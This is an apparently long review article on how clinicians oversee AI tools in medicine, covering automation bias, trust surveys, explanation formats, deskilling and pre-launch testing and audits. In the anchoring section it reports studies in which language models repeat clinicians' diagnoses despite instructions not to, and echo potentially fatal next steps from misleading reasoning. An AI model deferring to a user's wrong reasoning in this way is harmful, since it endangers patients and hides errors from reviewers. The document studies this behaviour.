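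This trial also has weaknesses. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which makes the assistant seem more useful than it would if those doctors had a search engine. One of the listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in real care. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to a specialist. The chatbot took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report that specialists read for an average of 15 seconds before the consultation. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it.

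If the specialists had adopted the chatbot's conclusions, their notes on patients who used it might have differed from their notes on other patients. The researchers tried to classify the notes by whether the patient had used the chatbot, and did no better than chance (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.57). They also found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call these results compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

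That conclusion is too strong. If a chatbot usually suggests what the specialist would have concluded anyway, a specialist could copy every report and the notes would still look normal. A few copied mistakes among hundreds of notes would hardly affect the classification either. In a separate comparison, the specialists' diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. The remaining notes had nothing to compare. This agreement might mean that the chatbot was accurate or that specialists followed it, and it is hard to tell which without planted errors. The trial does make it unlikely that the chatbot changed these specialists' practice in any large and consistent way.

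### Whether the clinician or the model answers first

A clinician who reads the AI's diagnosis before thinking about the case may fix on it and consider too few alternatives, which psychologists call anchoring. Clinicians could avoid this by making their own diagnosis before asking the AI for a second opinion. But if they tell the AI their diagnosis, it may repeat that diagnosis, because language models also tend to anchor on what users tell them.

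In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the use of AI before and after physicians made their own diagnoses. The trial included 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group diagnosed the case using conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the system could produce a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own, with criticisms of each.

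Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before answering and 82% when they saw it after giving initial answers, which averaged 75%. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. But the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. In the other group, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after physicians saw the AI's analysis.

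The model's answers matched the clinician's much more closely when it answered second, although its instructions told it to disregard the clinician's answer when forming its own. The researchers sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and checked whether the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses. It did in one case (3%) when the model answered first and in 14 cases (48%) when it answered second. The overlap in recommended next steps also rose, from 24% to 52%.

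Newer models are less prone to repeating the clinician's diagnoses, but they still do it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model first answered alone, then after seeing an expert's reasoning, and separately after seeing reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis.

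Expert reasoning made every model configuration more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 points on average. Some of that gain was probably copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. The misleading reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with extended reasoning turned off, and between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher settings. A hospital that picks a faster, cheaper setting may therefore unknowingly get a model that is more likely to go along with a clinician's wrong reasoning.

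The misleading reasoning also included next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-5 at its highest setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1%. Running each request 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Accuracy also recovered when the request included a note that the clinician was uncertain, which is easy to add.

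It is better for the clinician and the model to reach their diagnoses independently. The software can send the model the patient's details without the clinician's opinion, and hide the result until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recommend that clinicians judge the case before the model does or in parallel with it, and that any disagreement go to a second clinician who has seen neither answer.

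This takes more of the clinician's time than reading a suggestion, and the results from Everett and colleagues don't suggest that it would produce higher scores than showing the AI's answer first. But agreement between the clinician and the AI would be stronger evidence for the diagnosis. The model would still depend on the history the clinician took, so both analyses would lack any information the clinician didn't ask about.

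### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

Vendors often add explanations to a diagnosis so that clinicians can judge it for themselves. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations help. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis (a chain of thought).

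| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. In the step-by-step format, every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation.

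The ranked list did worst, even though doctors are taught to consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Perhaps a list of five seems thorough enough that the reader stops adding to it. Many diagnostic tools, including the assistant in the Spanish trial, present their suggestions as a list.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. But the table suggests that part of the gain came simply from GPT-4 giving better advice in that format. When the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, though it kept one in a statistical model that adjusted for correctness. Radiologists also followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis.

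The figures for wrong advice come from very few cases. Out of 20 cases per format, GPT-4 made four errors in its step-by-step answers, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven in the top diagnosis on its lists. One or two unusually convincing mistakes could account for much of the difference between formats. A hospital choosing a format should not assume that a longer explanation is safer, and could test each format on its own clinicians using the same planted errors.

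### Whether a reviewer can lower accuracy

If the AI is right more often than the clinician, a clinician who overrules it may do more harm than good. This objection to human review goes back at least to *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 50 physicians were each given up to six cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

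One possible reason is that physicians dismissed good advice. Another is that they received worse advice, because the researchers carefully refined the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians wrote their own. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring method, but their system had detailed instructions built in, and physicians pasted in the whole case. The model alone averaged 87%, and the groups using it averaged 82% and 85%. Better design seems to have removed most of the gap, but the physicians still did not measurably improve on the model's score.

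Clinicians can rely on AI too little as well as too much, at least with image software. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet seeing its results did not improve their performance on average, because they gave those results too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases in which its confidence is high, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing clinicians its opinion only when they are unsure.

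On some tests, AI working alone is now much more accurate than physicians working without it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

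With an AI this accurate, a reviewer has many more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Accuracy after review is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, so review improves accuracy only if *b*/*a* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). At 83% accuracy, *b* must be nearly five times *a*, so a reviewer who spoils 5% of the correct answers must fix about 24% of the wrong ones to break even. At 60% accuracy, fixing 7.5% would be enough.

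When physicians supervised Google's g-AMIE, their edits made the list of possible diagnoses worse more often than they improved it. Hospitals therefore cannot assume that clinicians' review will improve an AI's diagnoses. To tell whether review helped, they should record the AI's answer, the clinician's own answer and the final decision separately.

The Microsoft study does not show that hospitals should remove the reviewer. Its physicians and AI worked on simulated patients, whose answers and test results were available on request. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and sometimes look much sicker than their history suggests. The comparison also favors the AI on the hardest cases, because a generalist who met one in practice would normally call a specialist.

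Average accuracy is also a poor measure of safety because it counts every error equally. A reviewer who changes five correct diagnoses of a mild rash to incorrect ones and catches one missed heart attack lowers average accuracy but probably prevents more harm than they cause.

A reviewer who is less accurate than a model can still be useful if they make different mistakes from the model. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. A physician may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would repeat, but only if the physician forms an independent opinion.

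The objection is also much weaker for notes, letters and messages. In a diagnostic experiment, the clinician and the model usually have the same facts, and the model may interpret them better. A clinician reviewing a draft note was in the room and may know facts the model never received, such as that the patient never agreed to start aspirin. Better reasoning can't supply those facts, so a model's high diagnostic score is not a good reason to stop reading its notes.

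### Loss of skill

To check a diagnosis independently, reviewers must be able to make one themselves, and regular use of AI might erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study that compared doctors' unassisted colonoscopies before and after their clinics began to use such software routinely. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it.

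That is about a fifth fewer, but the study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Sánchez treats the drop as a signal that needs confirmation.

The same kind of software clearly helps while it is in use. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If this gain and the loss of skill applied to the same doctors, patients would be better off overall as long as the software ran in at least about 30% of procedures. The loss of skill would matter most when the software was unavailable, or when it missed a growth and the doctor had to spot it unaided.

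These results do not transfer directly to language models. Software that marks polyps replaces part of a visual search that doctors would otherwise practise many times a day. A language model that suggests diagnoses replaces the work of thinking of possible explanations and deciding what to ask next. Doctors might lose that skill faster because they would no longer have to think of explanations themselves, but they might also learn from the model, as they do from a good colleague. Of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised, only the colonoscopy study examined whether doctors keep their skills.

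The concern for trainees is that they may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that using the models as answer engines could weaken trainees' ability to generate diagnoses and set priorities, but much of the support for this comes from opinion papers and surveys. There is slightly more evidence that training protects against bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions with 20 residents, a higher level of training was associated with much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). That estimate is very uncertain because the sample was so small, and experienced radiologists also did badly with wrong suggestions in the earlier mammography experiment.

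To find out whether language models erode diagnostic skill, researchers would have to test clinicians without AI before they start using a model and again months later, alongside similar clinicians who have not used one. Until then, recording their own diagnosis before seeing the model's would at least keep clinicians in practice. Hospitals could also set aside some teaching cases for trainees to work through without AI.

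## What clinicians and patients trust, and how trust changes checking

A clinician who trusts an AI tool will probably check its output less. Checking less saves time when the output is correct but lets errors through when it is wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know how much its staff trust each tool and whether that trust is justified.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the task at hand warrants. A doctor with calibrated trust in an ambient scribe might skim its note on a routine blood pressure check, but would read every line after a visit in which the patient's spouse also talked about their own health, because scribes sometimes attribute one person's history to another.

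People can trust automation too much or too little. Stoiacovici and colleagues use two terms from human factors research: misuse, which is relying on automation more than its reliability warrants, and disuse, which is rejecting it without good reason. The radiologists who gave too little weight to software that outperformed most of them are an example of disuse.

A high trust score is not a good result in itself. A score of 80 out of 100 might be appropriate for a tool's summaries of medication lists but far too high for its discharge letters. In the simulation where physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in draft replies, 90% of them said afterwards that they trusted the AI, so a hospital that measured only trust would have counted the result as a success.

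Studies of trust measure different things. Stated trust is what people say when asked, for example, whether AI-written text is accurate. Intention to use is whether they plan to work with the tool. Observed reliance is what they do with a particular output, such as sending a draft unchanged. Only observed reliance affects the patient directly, and the other two are poor substitutes for it. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 57% to 58% of physicians were enthusiastic about documentation tools, but only 28% had brought them into their practice. A clinician may also distrust a tool and still send its draft unread at the end of a long clinic.

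Observed reliance can also be misleading as a sign of trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists some behavioural signs of trust, including how long a clinician takes to decide and whether they accept a recommendation. But a clinician may agree quickly because they had already reached the same conclusion.

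Acceptance rates are especially hard to interpret when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and two clinicians each review all 1,000 and accept 950. The first accepts 95% of drafts whether or not they are sound, and so accepts about 48 with errors. The second accepts 99% of the sound drafts and 19% of the faulty ones, and so accepts about 10 with errors. Their acceptance rates in the usage log would be the same, although only the second clinician has calibrated trust.

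### What clinicians say would earn their trust

Tun and colleagues reviewed 27 studies, published between 2020 and 2024, of health workers' trust in AI decision support. Most of the tools were not language models. They included a calculator for blood transfusions, systems that recommended treatment for sepsis, and software that detected eye disease. One study used ChatGPT to improve alerts about diabetes medication. The findings may not transfer well to notes and letters drafted by AI, which contain many claims that could each be wrong.

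The review groups the influences on trust into eight themes:

- transparency about how the system works
- training and familiarity
- ease of use
- reliable clinical performance
- validation in different clinical settings
- ethics, including legal liability
- design centred on people
- control over the tool and the final decision.

Reliable performance and validation give clinicians a reason to trust a tool. Transparency and training might help them tell its good advice from its bad. Ease of use could raise trust in good and poor tools alike. Tun and colleagues acknowledge that trust is valuable only when the system is reliable, but their stated aim is to find ways to increase trust, which is not always the same as matching it to the system's reliability.

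Sixteen of the 27 studies were purely qualitative, and another six combined qualitative and quantitative methods. Interviews are a good way to find out why a nurse ignores an alert, but they cannot show which of the eight themes matters most or whether acting on any of them would reduce errors.

A more recent survey shows how much clinicians' answers about trust depend on the question. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025. Most worked in intensive care and emergency departments. While 79% said that understanding the AI's output increased their trust, only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

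Trust also varied with how ill the patient was. Three-quarters of the clinicians would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one. At least 16 of the 57 must have said they would trust AI with a stable patient without agreeing that it was reliable.

This pattern may reflect caution about high stakes rather than calibrated trust. The questions concerned hypothetical patients and did not involve a tool with a known error rate for each group. A clinician has good reason to check more carefully when a mistake could be fatal, even if the software is equally accurate for every patient. If a tool were less accurate for stable patients, these clinicians would still trust it most with those patients.

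Radiologists in the experiment on explanations followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. An explanation helps clinicians judge when to trust an answer only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong. A feature that only makes clinicians feel they understand the output could increase misuse.

In the Emory survey, 79% of clinicians agreed that overreliance on AI poses risks to patients, though only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice. In separate interviews with 11 clinicians, ten preferred alerts that asked them to opt in to the AI's recommendation, and seven preferred recommendations linked to evidence. The clinicians were reacting to mock-ups that differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature they liked. Several of the researchers were also involved in a trial of the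 system the mock-ups were based on.

The American Medical Association asked a much larger group, 1,692 physicians, what would make it easier to adopt AI. Not all of them answered every question in the survey, which ran in January and February 2026.

| What physicians want | Share |
|---|---|
| More education and training on AI | 92% |
| Validation of safety and efficacy, rated important | 88% |
| Assurances about data privacy, rated important | 86% |
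| To be consulted about adoption in their practice, or responsible for it | 85% |

Physicians' top priorities for regulation were clear rules on liability for errors and monitoring of tools after they reach the market. When asked what would help them assess and introduce a tool, they most often chose clinical evidence and implementation guides.

These are sensible conditions, and a hospital could meet several of them by involving the physicians who will review the AI's output before it signs a contract. Those physicians might know, for instance, that a discharge tool cannot see the emergency department's notes. But such high figures are little help in ranking priorities, since few people would call proof of safety unimportant. The figures also don't show that physicians will wait for that proof. Most already had AI in their practice, although few studies had tested these tools in real care.

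The survey also cannot show which liability rules would make patients safer. Physicians might check less carefully if they believed the vendor was responsible.

### The Timișoara survey

The best questionnaire for examining the link between trust and checking was carried out in Timișoara, in western Romania. Between January and March 2026, Stoiacovici and colleagues invited all 315 eligible staff at a large specialist hospital and its affiliated university to take part. They analysed answers from 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists. Of these, 56 were regular users, meaning they had used a language model at least weekly for three months to draft, edit, summarise or translate clinical documents.

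Half of the regular users were residents, doctors still in specialist training, and 89% used ChatGPT. The most common tasks were referral or discharge letters (79%), discharge summaries (70%) and translation (63%). Other clinicians often act on these letters and summaries without having met the patient during the hospital stay.

The regular users estimated that they checked 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Of these users, 64.3% had encountered at least one clinically relevant error. The questionnaire defined this as an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had entered the record uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or a missing diagnosis.

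Users who had more trust in the accuracy of AI-written text tended to check less of it. Spearman's correlation, which compares people's rankings on two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.31. Based on the square of that figure, differences in trust would account for only about a tenth of the variation in the rankings for checking. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from 56 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53, a fairly strong relationship, to −0.06, almost none.

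Trust may lead people to check less, but checking less may also lead them to trust the tool more, because they find fewer errors. If both happen, a clinician who began by skipping a few checks could see less and less reason to resume them. The kind of work could also explain why people who trust the tool check less. A resident who mainly translates simple letters may see few errors, and so have good reason to trust the tool and check less.

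Users who had encountered an error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also find more errors, so this difference could appear even if nobody had changed their habits.

The 64% is the share of users who had ever met an error, which depends partly on how many outputs they had read, so it also doesn't measure how often the tools make mistakes. A user who notices an error in one output in 60 has about a 63% chance of having met one after 60 outputs, and a user who notices one in 200 has about the same chance after 200. The 20 users who had not noticed an error may have had accurate outputs, used the tools less, or overlooked the errors.

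Checking 70% of outputs could be reasonable or dangerous, depending on which ones the clinician leaves out. Suppose a hospital's staff use AI to write 1,000 documents. If 1% of the 600 simple documents and 10% of the 400 complex ones contain an error, 46 documents are faulty. The table shows how many of those 46 would go unchecked if staff always checked 700 documents.

| Which 700 documents staff check | Faulty documents nobody checks |
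|---|---|
| All 400 complex ones and 300 simple ones | 3 |
| A random selection | about 14 |
| All 600 simple ones and 100 complex ones | 30 |

Staff with calibrated trust would fit the pattern in the first row, while a tired doctor who checks short documents and skims long ones might be closer to the last. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish selective checking from complacency. The trust questions were also about generative AI tools in general, so the answers do not show whether users trusted translations more than discharge summaries.

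The regular users' average trust score was only 44.4 out of 100, compared with 31.6 for non-users. About three-quarters of each group were concerned about factual errors, but confidentiality worried 30% of users and 66% of non-users. Concern about errors therefore did not seem to keep people from using the tools, and it did not lead users to check everything.

Better guidance might help, since only about one in five respondents knew of any institutional guidance on generative AI. Without guidance, each doctor has to decide alone whether a translated letter needs a full check. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend that hospitals specify how staff should check discharge summaries and referral letters against the record for omissions, and that they train staff with realistic examples of omissions and fabrications. Such training seems more likely to calibrate trust than a general course on AI,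 but nobody has yet tested it on these users.

All these numbers are rough. Clinicians estimated their own checking, and most know they are supposed to check. They may also have had different ideas of what counts as "line by line". Only 40% of the invited staff were included in the analysis, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. One Romanian hospital where people mostly used a consumer chatbot may not resemble one with a tool built into its record system.

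### Patients' comfort with AI and clinician oversight

Two recent polls of American patients seem to contradict each other. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford-led survey, published in October, in which only about a quarter of adults were comfortable with health care providers using AI. A month later, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a Gallup poll in which more than half were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if a clinician could review and override them.

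Public opinion is unlikely to have doubled in a month. Two other polls help explain the gap. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. The research firm SSRS polled 1,007 adults in January.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Comfortable or open |
|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues | Providers using AI | about 25% |
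| Yam and colleagues | AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment | 30% |
| SSRS | AI as part of their care | 42% |
| Gallup, reported by Vaidya | AI decisions that a clinician can review and override | over 50% |

Gallup's question included the safeguard of a doctor checking the result. Someone asked only about "providers using AI" has to guess whether a doctor will check, and may assume that nobody will. People may also be more willing to say they are "open to" something than "comfortable" with it.

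The answer options also affect the results. Nearly a third of the people in the Stanford-led survey were neutral about their provider using AI. If they had been forced to choose and had split evenly, about 41% of respondents would have been comfortable, which alone would close roughly half of the gap with Gallup. In the Pew survey, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% were comfortable, so only 10% gave neither answer.

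Pew's results show a similar effect within one group of people. Most were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, but about half or more were open to AI analysing or explaining scans and laboratory tests if a human did the final review. For translation, 52% accepted AI with a human's final review and another 26% accepted AI on its own. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims without human review. The questions also differed in task, so they do not isolate the effect of mentioning a reviewer. A pollster could isolate it by adding "and a clinician can override it" to a random half of the questionnaires.

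Differences between samples probably explain less of the gap, though they could explain some of it. Pew uses a nationally representative panel of randomly selected adults (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*). SSRS also draws a random sample, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The Stanford-led team weighted its results to match the national population, but weighting cannot correct for every difference, and a sample with more AI users would give more favourable answers. In the team's survey, 36.6% of those who had used AI for health care said they trusted it a lot or a great deal to interpret test results, compared with 10.4% of those who had not. As in Timișoara, it is unclear whether use builds trust or trusting people are more likely to use AI.

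Some groups are much more doubtful about AI than average. In the Pew survey, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Among adults under 30, the share who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. A clinic with many lower-income or young patients should not assume that they share the national majority's view.

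Clinicians seem to underestimate how many patients accept AI with oversight. In the same Gallup research, only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the patients' own figure (Yesil, 2026, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*). Part of this gap could again come from wording, if the clinicians were not thinking of decisions they could override.

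The patients answered on the assumption that review will work. A person who is comfortable because a doctor can override the AI may not know that the doctor has 30 seconds to read each draft. In the last phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a physician will review only about one renewal in ten. Patients might feel differently if the question stated how often reviewers miss errors, but we can't tell from these polls.

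*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of adults consider it extremely or very important that providers tell them when AI is involved. In Timișoara, only about half of the staff thought disclosure was necessary, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the surveys took place in different countries and asked different questions. California's exemption for reviewed messages removes a notice that could prompt patients to question an odd instruction or a misspelled drug name.

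### What questionnaires can tell a hospital about safety

Even if clinicians accurately report how much they check, their reports don't show how well they check. Suppose a line-by-line check finds half of the errors in a document. A clinician who checks 70% of documents, chosen at random, would then find 35% of all errors. Checking every document would raise this to 50%. If the clinician still checked 70% of documents but found 80% of the errors in them, the share would rise from 35% to 56%.

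In questionnaires, clinicians' admissions of skipped checks are more informative than claims of thorough checking, because clinicians have little reason to exaggerate how often they skip a check. When regular users admit to leaving 30% of outputs without a full check, the true share is probably at least that high. Questionnaires can also reveal problems that testing the software would not, such as staff who have never heard of the hospital's policy or have no time to follow it.

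Hospitals could learn more from these surveys by asking about specific tasks rather than whether staff trust AI. For example, a hospital could ask staff how many of 100 AI-drafted discharge letters they would expect to contain a serious error, then have independent reviewers examine a sample. If the reviewers find five per 100, staff who expected one trust the AI too much for that task, while staff who expected 20 may be spending time on checks that would do more good elsewhere.

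The hospital would still have to find out whether staff act on what they believe. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest comparing what clinicians say about their checking with the omissions and errors that independent reviewers find in the final record. If the clinicians who report the most checking leave as many errors as their colleagues, the hospital should change how clinicians check before asking them to check more.

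## Testing on local cases before launch and monitoring afterwards

Before any clinician relies on a tool, a hospital can run it silently on its own patients' cases and compare the tool's errors with those of its clinicians. The hospital then launches the tool to a small group. After that, experts check samples of the output, and the hospital retests the tool whenever the model changes.

### Silent testing

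In a silent trial, the software runs on live patient data, but clinicians don't see its output, so it cannot affect care. *STEP* (2026) describes a system for running such trials in pathology and cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

Developers can find the cruder problems even earlier, on old data. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment at Johns Hopkins, separate from the live record system, where researchers ran a GPT model on 6,941 messages from 497 patients. Some of its draft replies were long and generic and did not address the patient's concern. The model also sometimes misidentified a patient as a carer because the patient had mentioned a spouse. The privacy software removed some drug names along with personal details, which may have made the drafts worse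 than they would be in use. The study tested whether the environment worked and did not measure the model's accuracy.

A hospital that silently tests a drafting tool gets two versions of each document, one from the clinician and one from the software. Reviewers can count the errors in both without knowing which is which. This comparison is much harder after launch, because clinicians will have read the draft before they finish their own version.

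Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, kept a comparison group after launching AI Consult, a tool that shows clinicians red, yellow or green alerts during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the tool kept running for clinicians in this group without showing them its alerts. Penda could therefore count the alerts they would have received and compare them with those of clinicians who saw the alerts.

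The developers of PEACH, a chatbot for care around operations, used a looser version of silent testing. *AI is already in the theatre of war* describes how clinicians made their own decision first and then compared it with the chatbot's answer. Accuracy was high across 240 real uses, but if a dangerous error occurs once in 500 uses, a test of 240 has only about a 38% chance of including one.

Silent testing also cannot show what clinicians will do with the output. A tool may do well in a silent trial and still cause harm if clinicians tend to accept the few errors it makes.

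### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose using this stage to find out whether the model and the clinicians make the same mistakes. Evaluators record each clinician's diagnosis and plan before the clinician sees the model's answer. They run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. In their invented example, a hospital does this for 1,000 cases:

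| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5% (the double-fault rate). Overall, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5%, or 0.71%, of cases. The observed rate is 2.1 times that.

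The model is right in 92.5% of all cases but in only 84% of the 95 cases that clinicians get wrong. That leaves 15 errors, compared with about seven if it were as accurate on these cases as it is overall. The model therefore protects patients less than its overall accuracy suggests, because it is less accurate on the cases where clinicians most need help.

Even 15 errors is optimistic, because reaching it requires someone to settle every disagreement correctly. The clinician and the model disagree in 140 cases, of which the clinician is right in 60 and the model in the other 80. Clinicians who always kept their own answer would make 95 errors, and clinicians who always adopted the model's would make 75. If an independent second clinician settled 80% of the disagreements correctly, 28 errors would remain, and the 15 that the clinician and the model share would bring the total to 43.

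Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if its double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate that independent errors would produce. In the example, the limit would be about 0.86%. The tool narrowly fails because the 95% confidence interval for its observed rate, 0.9% to 2.5%, is entirely above that limit.

An audit of 1,000 cases is sometimes enough to reject a bad pairing of clinician and model, but rarely enough to approve a good one. If a clinician and a model with these error rates erred independently, both would be wrong in about seven of the 1,000 cases on average. The whole confidence interval would fall below the limit only if the audit found two or fewer such cases, which would happen in about 3% of audits. With 20,000 cases, 60% of audits would pass, but experts would need more than 3,300 hours to review them if each case took ten minutes. A hospital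 with an inconclusive result would have to add cases or restrict the tool to certain kinds of patients.

The limit of 1.2 also seems too strict. Some cases are hard for everyone, so most pairs will probably share more errors than expected by chance. Amoei and colleagues themselves cite evidence that breast lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. In their example, the rule excludes a model that could have caught 80 of the clinicians' 95 errors. A model that was wrong in 15% of cases, independently of the clinicians, would meet the limit, even though it would share about 14 errors with them and make another 136 of its own. The audit's separate accuracy requirement would have to exclude that model.

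A hospital would therefore do better to look at all four counts than at the ratio alone. It should also look separately at cases where an error could cause serious harm, for which Amoei and colleagues recommend a tighter limit. If such cases make up 1% of the total, an audit of 1,000 cases will include only about ten of them. The hospital should then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because the first round shows only what the model could catch if clinicians responded to it correctly.

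Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind that used a hospital's own cases. Such audits also suit diagnoses better than letters or notes, which have no single correct version to check against.

### A limited launch

Duke University's health system launched its tool Scout in stages. Scout answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one of the more detailed published accounts of a staged launch, reports that Duke began with a randomised trial in late 2025. Scout cut the time tasks took by 37.6%, and a manual check of 187 of its claims found nothing fabricated. Duke gradually gave more people access during and after the trial, and 867 had used Scout by July 2026. It then opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, provided users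 completed a course of about 11 minutes.

Two defects were found months after the trial ended. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that the model occasionally misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. Duke instructed the model to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate doses. In May, developers found that part of the search could fail midway, which could have let Scout answer without supporting evidence. They moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before every new release.

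Both defects were rare enough that a well-run trial could miss them. If a check of 187 claims finds no fabrication, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. A slow launch gives testers time to find such errors while fewer patients are exposed to them.

Duke also sets conditions for spreading the instructions that users write and save for reuse:

| Number of users | Evidence required |
|---|---|
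| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user checks every output |
| About 1–5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
| About 6–20 | At least 30 runs evaluated, including for safety, and training material for users |
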